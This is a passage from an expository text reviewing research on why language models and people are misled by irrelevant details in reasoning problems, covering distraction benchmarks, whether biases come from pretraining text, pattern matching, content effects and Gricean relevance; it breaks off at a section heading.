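Gupta and colleagues compared several kinds of distraction on the same models, using a benchmark called CogLoadBench. Its tasks are arithmetic word problems, chains of changes, and analogies. In a chain, A becomes B, B becomes C and so on, and the model has to connect the two ends. In an analogy, the model has to work out a rule, such as "add an exclamation mark", from examples and apply it to a new case.

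For each task, the researchers changed five features of the prompt: the number of distractors, their similarity to the target problem, whether the model also had a second job, the order of the sentences, and how explicitly the prompt stated each fact. The distractors were whole extra problems rather than clauses, and the prompt told the model which question to answer. The five models were small by current standards, with between 4 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The table gives their average accuracy before and after some of these changes.

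| Change to the prompt | Word problems | Chains | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 extra problems instead of none | 89.3% → 86.8% | 93.3% → 90.8% | 75.5% → 38.3% |
| Similar distractors instead of dissimilar ones | 87.8% → 79.7% | 93.8% → 97.8% | 52.3% → 21.0% |
| A multiplication to do as well | 88.3% → 85.1% | 97.2% → 94.3% | 45.0% → 38.6% |
| Sentences from all the problems mixed together | 89.5% → 55.1% | 97.9% → 83.7% | 49.7% → 18.5% |
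| A fact left for the model to infer | 88.9% → 81.0% | 91.3% → 54.4% | 48.6% → 37.3% |

Adding 19 extra word problems had little effect on the models' accuracy, and adding 49 lowered it by 14 points. Accuracy on analogies fell far more because each extra example can suggest a different rule. Word problems similar to the question also did more harm. If the question is about Julia's scones, a problem about Julia's cookies that calls for different operations does more harm than one about Gavin's catches. In the chains, similar distractors did no harm, probably because the names in the question identify the right chain. Distractors seem to do the most harm when they suggest a competing way to solve the problem, which also fits Codex's trouble with on-topic sentences.

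Mixing up the sentences did the most harm to word problems. When Gupta and colleagues shuffled sentences only within each problem, accuracy fell to 76.3%, so more than half of the lost accuracy came from mixing the problems together. Each sentence was still labeled with its problem's number and its position in that problem. In one example, Julia has 276 tarts, hands out 44, gets back 19 and loses 10, and the total is the same in any order. For a problem like that, the model only had to collect the sentences labeled with the problem's number.

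One kind of second task, remembering three words and repeating them at the end, barely changed the models' accuracy on the word problems, which was 88.5% with the task and 88.3% without it. People might find this harder, but comparing them with the models would be unfair because the words stayed in the prompt, where the models could look back at them.

Gupta and colleagues based the five features on research with people, and they predict how people will respond to each. For example, they expect similar distractors to cause more errors than dissimilar ones, and they suggest that some wrong answers may come from the distractors. They leave testing these predictions on people to future work.

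### A score for distraction inside the model

Gupta and colleagues also looked for signs of distraction inside the models. Their Extraneous Load Score uses 30 measurements of a model's internal activity as it reads a prompt, before it writes anything. These describe how strong the activity is, how concentrated it is, how much it changes from layer to layer, and how closely the internal representation of the question matches that of the rest of the prompt. If $\phi(x)$ stands for the 30 measurements on a prompt $x$, the score is

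$$\text{ELS}(x) = \sigma(f(\phi(x)))$$

where $f$ is a small neural network and $\sigma$ squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1. Gupta and colleagues trained $f$ on pairs of prompts that contained the same problem, one easier to read and one harder, so that the harder one would get the higher score.

They tested the score on problems not used to train it and measured how often a harder prompt scored higher than an easier one. Guessing would give 50%. The rate was above 99% for extra problems, second jobs and mixed-up sentences, 92% for similar distractors, and 71% for facts left to infer. The score also depended little on the difficulty of the task itself. Harder arithmetic lowered the models' accuracy by 17 points but changed the score by only 6% of the usual gap between easy and hard presentation.

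The score detects particular kinds of messy prompt, which look different from one another inside the model, so it isn't evidence of a single internal state of being distracted. When Gupta and colleagues left one of the five features out of training and tested the score on it, the average result fell to 65%. The result was close to chance or below it for three of the features: similar distractors, second jobs, and facts left to infer. With four pairs of examples of the missing feature, the average rose to 85%.

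A score can also recognise a messy prompt without identifying what causes the errors. Gupta and colleagues labelled the training prompts by how they had changed them, not by whether the model then failed, and they counted similar distractors as a heavier load even in the chains, where accuracy went up. A better test is to change the model's internal activity and see whether its answers improve. They tried this on questions about long documents, damping the activity that went with a high score in two models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The answers improved by an average of 0.42 points out of 100, too little to show that they had found the cause of the errors.

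### Newer models

The same study tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on questions about legal contracts. Each prompt contained one passage with the answer and up to 49 passages from other contracts. The study scored each answer by how closely its words matched those of the correct passage. With no other passages, GPT-5 scored 68.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 78.0. Their scores fell to 40.8 and 53.6 with 49 random passages, and to 29.1 and 40.5 with 49 similar ones. These drops are large, but the task is closer to searching through documents than to ignoring one clause, and a person might also pick the wrong passage.

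GPT-5 did much better on a test of short logical problems. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) added varying numbers of irrelevant statements to problems about relations such as "in front of" and "behind", and GPT-5's scores stayed between 89.8% and 92.9%. The irrelevant statements were about things mentioned nowhere else in the problem, so a model could rule them out by name alone, as in the chains. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both date from 2025, and stronger models have since replaced them, so neither set of scores establishes how the best models of late 2026 would handle a clause like the one about the small kiwis.

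## The view that models inherited human habits from text

The simplest explanation for models' human-looking errors is that they learned from human writing. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, whether or not it was right. If some people who post answers to the chips problem write $6.00, a model that predicts those posts well must assign $6.00 some probability.

The idea that models pick up human habits from text is older than chatbots. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) cites a 2017 study by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, which found that programs learn gender and racial associations from statistical patterns in their training text. But the 2026 paper reports that the geopolitical bias it measured came from later training, so little can be inferred about the source of one bias from the source of another.

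### Copied errors and schoolbook habits

If models copy people's errors, the errors should depend on who seems to be writing. Struggling students' posts contain more mistakes than answer keys do, so a model should use the irrelevant detail more often after text that looks like a student's. It should also err about as often as the people it learned from. Copying alone could explain Phi-3-mini's results on problems with an irrelevant (NoOp) clause only if people did very badly on the same problems, and Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't test people.

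Schoolbooks could teach the habit even if they contained no errors. Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, describe the "rules of the game" that children learn at school, namely that the numbers in a problem are there to be used and that the answer is some combination of them. In a French study from 1980, researchers told first- and second-graders that a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked how old the captain is. About 78% of the children worked out an answer from the numbers, such as 36. They may have known that this made no sense but thought their teacher wanted a number.

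This habit usually works on ordinary word problems. Strohmaier and colleagues classed 95 of 100 random problems from GSM8K as standard, meaning that straightforward arithmetic with the given numbers solves them. They also cite a study in which researchers deleted the questions from problems in two older collections. Models still gave the right answer 60% to 80% of the time, so the story and the numbers were usually enough to suggest the calculation. *DAGGER* (2026), which tests models on word problems in Bangla, reports an average of 0.21 naturally occurring distractors per problem in its training data, so at least 79% of those problems had none.

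On this account, models didn't exactly inherit the habit from people. Children and models learned it from the same kind of book.

Strohmaier and colleagues also tested five OpenAI models on 39 classic problems that people get wrong when they follow the rules of the game. The share of acceptable answers rose from 51% for GPT-3.5-turbo to 80% for GPT-5. Even o3, a reasoning model that solved every standard problem, calculated an answer to 29% of the nonsensical ones without comment. Strohmaier and colleagues suggest that standard problems are the most common kind in training and that models have adapted to them. However, their review of 213 studies counted the problems that researchers use to test models, which may differ from those in pretraining text. Problems with missing information also differ from problems with an unneeded number.

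If models inherited their tendency to be distracted by irrelevant details from human text, base models should already have it, whether they copied errors or learned a convention. The tendency should also vary with the training text and fade if that text changes.

### Before and after later training

An early test seemed to contradict the first of these predictions. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with instruction-tuned versions, which had been trained further on examples of instructions and good responses. It tested for three biases known from psychology, including belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, and the decoy effect, which is closer to distraction. When people are choosing between two phones, adding a third that is plainly worse than one of them can change which of the original two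 they choose.

Each bias score is the rate at which a model gave a target answer when the prompt contained the biasing element, minus the rate when it didn't. A negative score means the element shifted the model's answers in the opposite direction from people's.

The base model T5 scored −0.03 on belief bias for valid arguments, and its tuned version, Flan-T5, scored 0.50. Mistral's score rose from 0.01 to 0.26 with tuning. The decoy effect was less consistent. Flan-T5 scored 0.20 when the decoy favoured the cheaper product and −0.18 when it favoured the more expensive one.

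These results suggest that later training created belief bias, but a base model could also score near zero for bias because it couldn't do the task. If it called every argument valid, it would give the same answer whatever the argument was about.

### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning. They used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. OLMo's developers had tuned it on Tulu-2, which contains conversations, and T5's had tuned it on Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues trained each base model on each dataset and ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which set the order of the training examples and the starting values of the newly trained parameters.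 To save money, they trained a limited set of added parameters and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

They then measured 32 biases, 30 of them with 1,000 test cases each. In a test of anchoring, for example, a manager must decide what share of testing equipment to devote to a new procedure. One version of the prompt includes an earlier question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. That number should be irrelevant, so anchoring is also related to distraction.

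Scores varied noticeably with the random seed. Three versions of OLMo that differed only in their seed scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on status-quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. Averages over seeds were steadier, and across the biases they correlated with the scores of the original tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

To compare whole patterns of bias, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a vector, or a point in a space with 32 dimensions. They grouped the points by base model and then by instruction data, and checked which grouping was tighter. One of their measures was the silhouette score, which for a single model is

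$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is its average distance from the other models in its group and $b$ is its average distance from the models in the other group. A score near 1 means that the groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means that they overlap.

Grouping the models by base model gave an average of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random grouping. The pattern held for six models that other people had built from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. For these six, using a score for every scenario instead of one for each bias, the figures were 0.096 for base model and 0.014 for instruction data.

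The base model mattered more than the instruction data, but not by much. Models that shared a base were, on average, about 11% closer to one another than models that didn't.

### From pretraining, but from people?

OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and training text, and any of these could produce the grouping. Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B are about the same size and more alike in design, so size probably isn't the whole explanation, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the text either. Itzhak and colleagues say one could pretrain the same model on different text, but call this "costly and unrealistic".

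Most of the 32 biases also have little to do with distraction. Thirty came from a benchmark on management decisions, and none of the tests includes an arithmetic problem with an unnecessary number.

The scores for belief bias on valid arguments raise a more serious problem. T5 scored 0.10 after training on Flan and 0.08 after training on Tulu-2, while OLMo scored −0.23 and −0.20. The sign depended on the base model, as the study's conclusion suggests. But OLMo's bias was the opposite of people's, because it recognised valid arguments less often when their conclusions were believable than when they were about made-up things. OLMo may well have acquired this bias in pretraining, but it can't have got it by copying the human one.

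The study's design also depended on OLMo and T5 having different biases. If both had absorbed human biases from human writing, their biases would probably be fairly similar.

### Misleading cues in base models

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied something closer to distraction in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions and counted how often models switched from a correct answer to the one the cue pointed to. One of the four main kinds of cue was an irrelevant fact about a wrong option.

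Most of the base models followed cues often when the prompt was plain text. In a chat format, four of the six base models could barely answer the questions, so there were few correct answers for a cue to change. After training on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with a misleading cue, one of them followed cues in chat format at least as often as the fully tuned model. The tuned versions may therefore look newly biased because tuning made them able to answer in that format. In plain text, tuning made four of the six models follow cues less.

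*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports almost the opposite, that base models hardly ever follow such cues. Differences in prompt format could explain the disagreement, and perhaps also the near-zero scores in *Instructed to Bias*.

Later training can also strengthen the effect of cues. Gupta, Zhang and Jin compared models before and after a final stage in which a program checks answers and rewards correct ones, and the effect grew in 12 of 13 comparisons. Rewarding correct answers can hardly have taught the models to copy people's mistakes.

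Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, followed one model, OLMo-3-7B, through four stages of training. They gave it open-ended requests, such as to choose a random popular butterfly, and looked for answers it kept repeating. Answers that it kept repeating even when the scenario changed were about as common after pretraining (9.8% of requests) as at the end of training (12.6%). Answers that dominated only under the original wording rose from 8.0% to 38.9% of requests. These answers are preferences, not errors, but the same test would work for lures. A lure that still distracts the model after rewording would be more likely to have been learned in pretraining.

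Some of the harm that irrelevant text does can't plausibly come from human habits. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before exam questions. GPT-5.5's overall accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, but its accuracy on some individual questions changed much more. Across eight models, the questions affected in one model didn't correlate with those affected in another (the average correlation was 0.00 on one large test). People don't write much about how nonsense affects their arithmetic, and if a shared habit were responsible, more of the same questions should have been affected across models.

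### Problems with quantities to spare

If models learn from their training text to use every number, then training them on text full of unneeded numbers should teach them not to. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a model the size of GPT-2, a small, early OpenAI model, only on synthetic word problems. Each problem could include quantities irrelevant to the question, which the solutions never calculated. For example, if a problem says that X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and asks for Y, the solution calculates X and then Y, but not E.

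The model learned to do the same. It solved 99% of new problems of the kind it had trained on, and its correct solutions contained almost no unnecessary steps. Ye and colleagues also changed only the question in some problems, which produced combinations unlike those in training. On the hardest of these, the model's correct solutions included an average of about 0.5 unneeded quantities.

To see why, they trained a simple classifier to read from the model's internal state whether a quantity was needed. When the model went on to calculate an unneeded quantity, the classifier had usually marked it as needed. The model seems to have misjudged what was relevant before it wrote anything.

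Learning to predict text therefore doesn't force a model to use every number. That fits the schoolbook account, as does the finding by Yang and colleagues that training a small model on many distractors protected it from them. But Ye and colleagues didn't train a matching model on problems without irrelevant details, so they can't show that the usual practice of leaving such details out causes models to use them by mistake when they appear.

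The slips on the changed questions count against the idea that models can learn such errors only from human text. This model was trained without any human solutions or mistakes, yet it still did unnecessary calculations when the problems became unfamiliar. The slips were mild, though, because the model then gave the right answer, like someone who works out the number of crates in the boxes problem but reports the number of boxes.

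Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, doubts that we can learn much about language models from the experiment. In *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models* (2024), he calls the problems gibberish and objects to their arithmetic, which starts again from zero after 22. In that system, if 7 children have 20 cookies each, they have 2 cookies in total. But he accepts that the model learned to avoid unnecessary steps, and finds this "rather interesting".

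Davis also gives an example of the common sense that the synthetic problems don't require. In a GSM8K problem, Mrs. Lim milks her cows twice a day, and the solver has to see that the answer shouldn't be doubled. In the synthetic problems, a solver can identify every relevant quantity by following the stated relationships. A model could master them and still mishandle a detail like the five small kiwis. Researchers still use the synthetic dataset, partly because the program that generates it can check every step of a solution, as *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) explains.

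### The missing experiment

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) have since used much smaller models to do something close to what Itzhak and colleagues thought unrealistic. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, they trained identical models with 163 million parameters on different mixtures of text and tested them on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger.

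Early in training, the models tended to choose whichever country the text had mentioned more often. Between France and Brazil, that would be France, although Brazil is about 15 times its size. Next they favoured whichever country came first, or last, in the question. With enough examples of correct comparisons in the text, they then learned to pick the right one. When Chan and colleagues evened out how often the text mentioned each country, the initial preference for the more frequently mentioned country became much weaker and the models learned the task sooner. The same phases appeared in the same order in larger models trained on ordinary text, though not every model went through all of them.

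This is good evidence that training text can cause a bad habit and that changing the text can weaken it. But the models could learn the shortcut without reading any text that said France is larger than Brazil. Countries that people mention more often tend to be larger, so the shortcut is often right, as is using every number in a schoolbook problem.

A similar experiment on distraction would need four versions of the same training text. Two would include worked solutions in which people wrongly used an irrelevant number, and two would have those solutions corrected. Within each pair, one version would contain only problems that use all their numbers, and the other would also contain problems with unneeded numbers. The models would otherwise have to be identical, and each version would need several random seeds. Researchers could then give the base models the chips problem, with and without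 the extra prices, and count how often they answered $6.00.

If removing people's mistakes from the training text made the lure rarer, models would have been copying those mistakes. If adding problems with spare numbers made it rarer, the schoolbook convention would be at least partly responsible. If neither change made a difference, the inheritance view would be hard to defend. Researchers could also check whether harder prices produced more lures, as they did in people, since a model that had learned people's mistakes in detail might show the same pattern.

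The main obstacle is model size. Chan and colleagues' small models couldn't learn to compare countries from natural text alone, and models of that size would probably struggle with word problems too. If a model can't solve a problem without the distractor, researchers can't tell whether the distractor would have misled it.

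## The view that both match problems to learned patterns

The pattern-matching view is about what happens inside a model when it processes an irrelevant detail, which that experiment wouldn't show even if it traced the habit to particular kinds of text. On this view, people and language models both respond to a problem as a whole, including its subject and wording, by relating it to patterns they have learned. A detail with no logical bearing on the answer is still part of what they respond to, so it can change the answer.

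Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, reject the contrast critics often draw between models that merely match patterns and people who really reason. A calculator that can add 3 and 5 can also add 5 and 3, because it uses the same procedure for all numbers. People are less consistent. Nearly all the adults Lupyan has tested could say what makes a number even, yet they often mistook numbers like 798 for odd, presumably because two of the three digits are odd. They also agreed that any three-sided polygon is a triangle, but left out lopsided ones when picking triangles from a set of pictures.

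The idea predates language models and comes from connectionism, a school of psychology that models the mind as a network of simple connected units. Studdiford and Lupyan quote Howard Margolis, who wrote in 1990 that cognition is "built out of sequences of patterned responses to cues". They contrast this with reasoning from an abstract world model, in which "north of" would work the same way whether a painting or Chicago was to the north.

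Supporters of this view don't regard pattern matching as a poor substitute for thought. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas gave models passages in which made-up words replaced most of the nouns, verbs and adjectives. In one passage, a model translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair", close to the original "He dragged a second chair". The rest of the passage was nonsense too, so the model had to rely mostly on word order, word endings and small words like "she" and "to". Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas think people manage mathematics and science because tools such as number systems, notation and diagrams help a pattern-matching mind handle abstract patterns.

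On this view, some people add all three prices in the chips problem because it looks like the many shopping problems in which adding is right. That would also explain why people were much more ready to say "cat" than "cta" when they looked at the packets. It is less clear why awkward prices produce more lures than round ones. They may make the problem look more like an arithmetic exercise, but that is a guess made after the fact.

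Pattern matching and inheriting habits from people can each occur without the other. A model might learn from schoolbooks to add every number it sees, whether the problem is about fruit, prices or ages. It would then have inherited a habit from people without matching problems by their content. The small model that Ye and colleagues trained on synthetic problems had no human solutions to copy, but it could still have matched new problems to ones it had seen.

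### Content effects

A content effect is a change in how well someone reasons when the subject matter changes but the logical structure doesn't. One example is the argument that all students read, and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays. The argument is invalid because the readers who write essays might not be students, but people often accept it. They are much less likely to accept an argument with the same structure when it concludes that some students are professors.

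For *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) wrote new problems of this kind and gave them to people and several models. The easiest task was to complete sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…". People and models usually got these right, whatever the content. Judging whether arguments were valid was harder, and content strongly affected the answers of both. They tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable, whether or not it followed from the premises.

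The individual arguments that people found harder were also harder for models, even after Lampinen and colleagues controlled for the type of argument. Models were also less confident on the arguments that people took longer to judge. But people and models made different errors on the Wason selection task, a card-choosing puzzle.

Base models showed content effects much like those of instruction-tuned models. This conflicts with the early finding that belief bias appeared only after tuning, but it doesn't show where the effects came from. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may have copied people's faulty inferences. Alternatively, they suggest, people and models may both have learned to rely on content because it is usually a good guide, since most of what people encounter, and most of what they write, is believable. In the second case, models would share a process with people without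 having copied it from them.

### How "true" and "valid" overlap inside a model

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked inside ten models to see how content affects a judgment about logic. They used 1,280 arguments about groups such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half had conclusions that are true in the real world and half had false ones. They measured the content effect as

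$$CE = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(A_{\text{valid, true}} - A_{\text{valid, false}}) + (A_{\text{invalid, false}} - A_{\text{invalid, true}})\right]$$

where each $A$ is the model's accuracy on one group of arguments, and "true" and "false" describe the conclusion. The score is 0 if the truth of the conclusion makes no difference and 1 if it decides every answer. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, recognised 100% of valid arguments when the conclusion was true and 61% when it was false. It rejected 98% of invalid arguments when the conclusion was false and 68% when it was true. That gives a score of about 0.35.

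Bertolazzi and colleagues then averaged the model's internal states over the arguments it called valid and subtracted the average over those it called invalid. The difference is a direction from "invalid" to "valid". They found a direction from "false" to "true" in the same way, using plain statements.

The two directions were quite similar, with a cosine similarity of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 in the two models described most fully (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). The "valid" direction had little in common with one that separated harmless requests from harmful ones, so the overlap doesn't just reflect a general signal for a favourable answer.

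When Bertolazzi and colleagues added the "true" direction to a model's internal state as it judged an argument, the model's answer often changed from "invalid" to "valid". Models whose "true" and "valid" directions were more alike tended to have larger content effects. An adjustment designed to separate the two judgments cut Qwen2.5-32B's content effect score from 0.35 to 0.07 and left its accuracy almost unchanged.

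This is good evidence that content can influence a judgment that should depend only on structure. But the overlap can't be the whole explanation. When Qwen2.5-32B wrote out its reasoning before answering, its content effect fell to 0.10, but across the ten models the two directions were about as similar with written reasoning as without it. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the overlap comes from training text, in which valid arguments usually have true premises.

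They also explain the human effect differently, favouring dual-process theory, which holds that people have a fast, intuitive system and a slower, analytical one. Lampinen and colleagues doubt that the behaviour requires two systems, because a single model can give biased answers with one prompt and logical answers with another.

### Coffee, stew and soup

Studdiford and Lupyan tested whether content matters as much in everyday reasoning about cause and effect. They wrote 433 short problems, each with a blank and two possible ways to fill it. Most were about someone called Ali who bumps tables, turns around or pushes wagons. The researchers gave 142 people on Mechanical Turk 55 problems each and also tested 46 models.

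Some of these problems effectively contain a distractor. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets colder or warmer. The stove shouldn't matter, but only 31% of people chose "colder". In another version, the soup got colder after Ali turned on the stove, and the question is whether the soup was on the table or the stove. 95% of people answered that one correctly. Anyone reasoning from a reliable model of soup and stoves should answer both correctly. One of the language models, gemma-3-27b, favoured the wrong answer in both versions.

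Overall, people were right 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The table compares their accuracy on eight of the eleven types of problem with the results of gemma-4-12b, an open model from Google. The model's margin measures how strongly it favoured the correct answer over the wrong one, so a negative margin means it favoured the wrong one.

| Type of problem | People correct | Model's margin |
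|---|---|---|
| An action changes an object's state | 92% | 15.7 |
| An action moves an object | 88% | 12.0 |
| An action leaves an object's state unchanged | 79% | 2.7 |
| Left, right, front and back, with distant places | 75% | 4.5 |
| An action leaves an object where it was | 70% | −1.0 |
| Left, right, front and back, with nearby objects | 67% | 1.3 |
| Compass directions, with distant places | 64% | −2.5 |
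| Compass directions, with nearby objects | 58% | −7.3 |

Human accuracy and the model's margin had a correlation of 0.89 across all eleven problem types, each split by whether the blank was a cause or an outcome. That correlation is somewhat inflated because Studdiford and Lupyan highlighted gemma-4-12b, the model that best fitted the human data. But the other open models did worse on similar types of problem. Within each type, people and models also had a moderate tendency to do worse on the same individual problems.

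People's errors don't seem to come from carelessness. Studdiford and Lupyan asked a second group of people to retry, later in the session, the problems they had got wrong and to justify their answers. An error on the first attempt raised the odds of an error on the second by a factor of 3.84. The paper gives this group's size as 70 in one place and 49 in another. Studdiford and Lupyan also checked whether some participants had used chatbots, which would have inflated the resemblance between people and models. They found no separate cluster of people whose answers were suspiciously close to a model's.

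They wrote another 96 problems from six templates, changing only one noun at a time to isolate the effect of content. When coffee was on the table and the stove was turned on, 79% of people said the coffee would get colder. Under 1% said this about stew when it replaced the coffee. The noun affected gemma-4-12b's answers even more than people's, and the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.40.

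Content affected how well people did, but not always in the way Studdiford and Lupyan's explanation predicts. They suggest that a city brings to mind a map, with fixed compass directions, while a painting brings to mind a room, where left and right are more natural. If so, people should do better on compass problems about cities and on left-and-right problems about paintings. The paper's discussion reports this pattern, but its results show that people did better with distant places on both kinds of problem.

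### Attention heads that respond to content

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the parts of a model that make its answers resemble people's. For each problem, they wrote three variants that changed only the content, for example by replacing "painting" with "mountain". They wrote three more that changed the structure, and with it the correct answer, for example by replacing "North" with "South".

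They took one attention head at a time, patched its output from a variant into the original problem, and recorded how much the margin for the correct answer changed:

$$\Delta = m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{patched}}$$

Suppose the original margin is 5. If patching in the head's output from the "mountain" variant lowers it to 2, the head scores 3 for content. If the output from the "South" variant lowers it only to 4, the head scores 1 for structure. Studdiford and Lupyan averaged these scores over all the problems and ranked the heads by the difference. They call the heads at one end of the ranking content-sensitive and those at the other abstraction-sensitive. To cover more models, they estimated the effects with a quicker method that counts only a head's direct contribution to the answer.

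Next, they used the heads' outputs to predict what share of people would solve each problem, fitting each prediction on the other problems. The content-sensitive heads gave better predictions, but the abstraction-sensitive heads also carried some information about human accuracy. Once the predictions accounted for the type of problem and how predictable its wording was, the content-sensitive heads' advantage was at most about 5% of the variation in human accuracy.

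The ablation results are stronger evidence. Studdiford and Lupyan switched off more and more heads and measured how well the model's margins still matched human accuracy. In gemma-4-12b, the correlation was about 0.2 lower when they removed content-sensitive heads than when they removed the same number of abstraction-sensitive or random ones. Removing abstraction-sensitive heads did less harm than removing heads at random. Across 15 models, the differences were smaller (0.12 to 0.14) but in the same direction.

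Removing the content-sensitive heads may make models resemble people less only because those heads are important for doing the task at all. A badly damaged model would stop resembling people whatever process it had used before. Across the 15 models, removing these heads also lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, which fits this explanation. But general damage can't easily explain the result in gemma-4-12b, where removing these heads appears to have lowered the average margin less than removing random heads did, while still reducing agreement with people more.

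Studdiford and Lupyan repeated the analysis on the problems that differed by one noun, and content-sensitive heads again predicted people's answers better. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only the noun changes within each template, and heads that aren't sensitive to nouns could hardly predict differences between people's answers about coffee and stew. The original 433 problems provide a fairer comparison because their structure varies too.

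Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that none of this shows that models lack abstract world models. They found heads that respond to structure, and conclude only that those heads contribute little to the resemblance between models and people.

### The half that nobody opened up

Studdiford and Lupyan infer how people solve problems from behaviour alone. They argue that human errors are consistent, that models can predict them, and that this ability depends on the models' content-sensitive heads. They think the simplest explanation is that people also match problems to learned patterns.

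A language model's ability to predict which problems people get wrong is weaker evidence than this suggests. People write about heating stew far more often than about leaving it on a table beside a lit stove. A model could learn that from text and so predict people's errors, whatever process people use. For example, people might have a sound abstract understanding of the situation but fail to apply it. Studdiford and Lupyan reply that such lapses would be sporadic, whereas the errors they found were consistent. This consistency is evidence against momentary inattention, but a person could also fail to apply what they know in the same way every time.

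They also accept that someone who makes one of these errors can stop and notice the mistake. In the preprint of *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen and colleagues note that neuroscientists generally locate the control of competing responses in frontal regions outside the brain's language areas, or in a network that connects with them. People who resist a tempting wrong answer may therefore rely on brain systems with no close counterpart in a model. Lampinen and colleagues think a model may have learned some control of its own that is more closely tied to how it processes language.

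If human-like errors are the mark of pattern matching, the best models might be doing something else. DeepSeek-R1 solved 90% of Studdiford and Lupyan's problems and GPT-5.2 solved 87%, compared with 71% for people. Both resembled people less than gemma-4-12b did, because they avoided mistakes that people often made.

Studdiford and Lupyan answer that nothing suggests these models are worse at matching patterns. They think a simpler explanation is that later training taught the models to form abstractions better suited to the task. They say they can't check this because they had no access to the models' internal workings. That is unavoidable for GPT-5.2, but DeepSeek has published R1's weights, so researchers with enough computing power could run the same ablations on it. R1 did still resemble people somewhat, writing longer chains of thought on the problems that people more often got wrong.

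The reply also makes the view harder to test, because if matching patterns can produce both the errors and their absence, accuracy alone can't count for or against it. The view does imply that a solver won't treat all problems with the same structure alike. But Studdiford and Lupyan didn't test arithmetic problems, so their results don't show whether lures become rarer when rewording makes a problem look unfamiliar.

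Finally, some answers scored as errors may not be errors. In one problem, a bowling ball is close to Ali, he throws it, and the question is whether it is now close to him or far away. The correct answer is supposed to be "close", apparently because bowling balls are heavy, but only 9.5% of people chose it. A bowling ball that someone has just thrown could reasonably count as far away. Studdiford and Lupyan concede that the problems are somewhat ambiguous, but reply that they asked only which of two answers was more likely. The retest doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because people who read a question differently from its author would give the same answer twice and could defend it.

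The contrast between coffee and stew has the same weakness. People often heat stew on a stove but seldom heat coffee there. Someone who reads that the stew is on the table and that Ali turns on the stove may conclude that Ali is about to heat the stew. That conclusion could come from a learned association between stew and stoves, or from a sensible guess about why the stove was mentioned.

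## The view that both reasonably assume the detail matters

On this view, people and models use irrelevant details because they assume that writers mention things for a reason. Someone reading a problem that mentions a stove, for example, may wonder why the writer included it. The assumption is usually right, and if it explains the errors, many of the answers that researchers mark wrong are sensible replies to misleading questions.

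### An inference about the writer

In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversation relies on unstated rules that speakers expect one another to follow. One of them, the maxim of relation, is to be relevant. When a remark seems irrelevant, listeners look for a meaning that would make it relevant. If you ask a colleague whether she is coming to lunch and she says she has a meeting at noon, you take that as a no.

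A reader can treat Oliver's five small kiwis in the same way. Writers usually have a reason for mentioning a detail, and since the question asks only for a number of kiwis, their size can matter only if it changes which ones count. The reader therefore leaves out the five small ones and answers 185.

Probability shows how strong this inference can be. Let $p$ be the chance that a detail of this kind matters, before the reader considers why the writer included it. Let $m_1$ be the chance that the writer would mention it if it mattered, and $m_0$ the chance that the writer would mention it if it didn't. Then

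$$P(\text{matters} \mid \text{mentioned}) = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Suppose that $p$ is 20%, $m_1$ is 90% and $m_0$ is 5%. The mention alone raises the chance that the detail matters from 20% to 82%. But if a program had picked the details at random, $m_1$ and $m_0$ would be equal, and the chance would stay at 20%. Ordinary school problems contain few spare details, so anyone who learned from them can reasonably assume that $m_0$ is small.

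A solver that assumes a detail matters must still decide what to do with it. Leaving out small kiwis is at least a natural guess, since people do discard poor fruit. o1-preview took 10% off Liam's bill because prices were lower last year. That is harder to justify, because the question was what he should pay now. Assuming relevance explains why a solver looks for a way to use a detail, but it justifies only some of those uses.

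### The captain again

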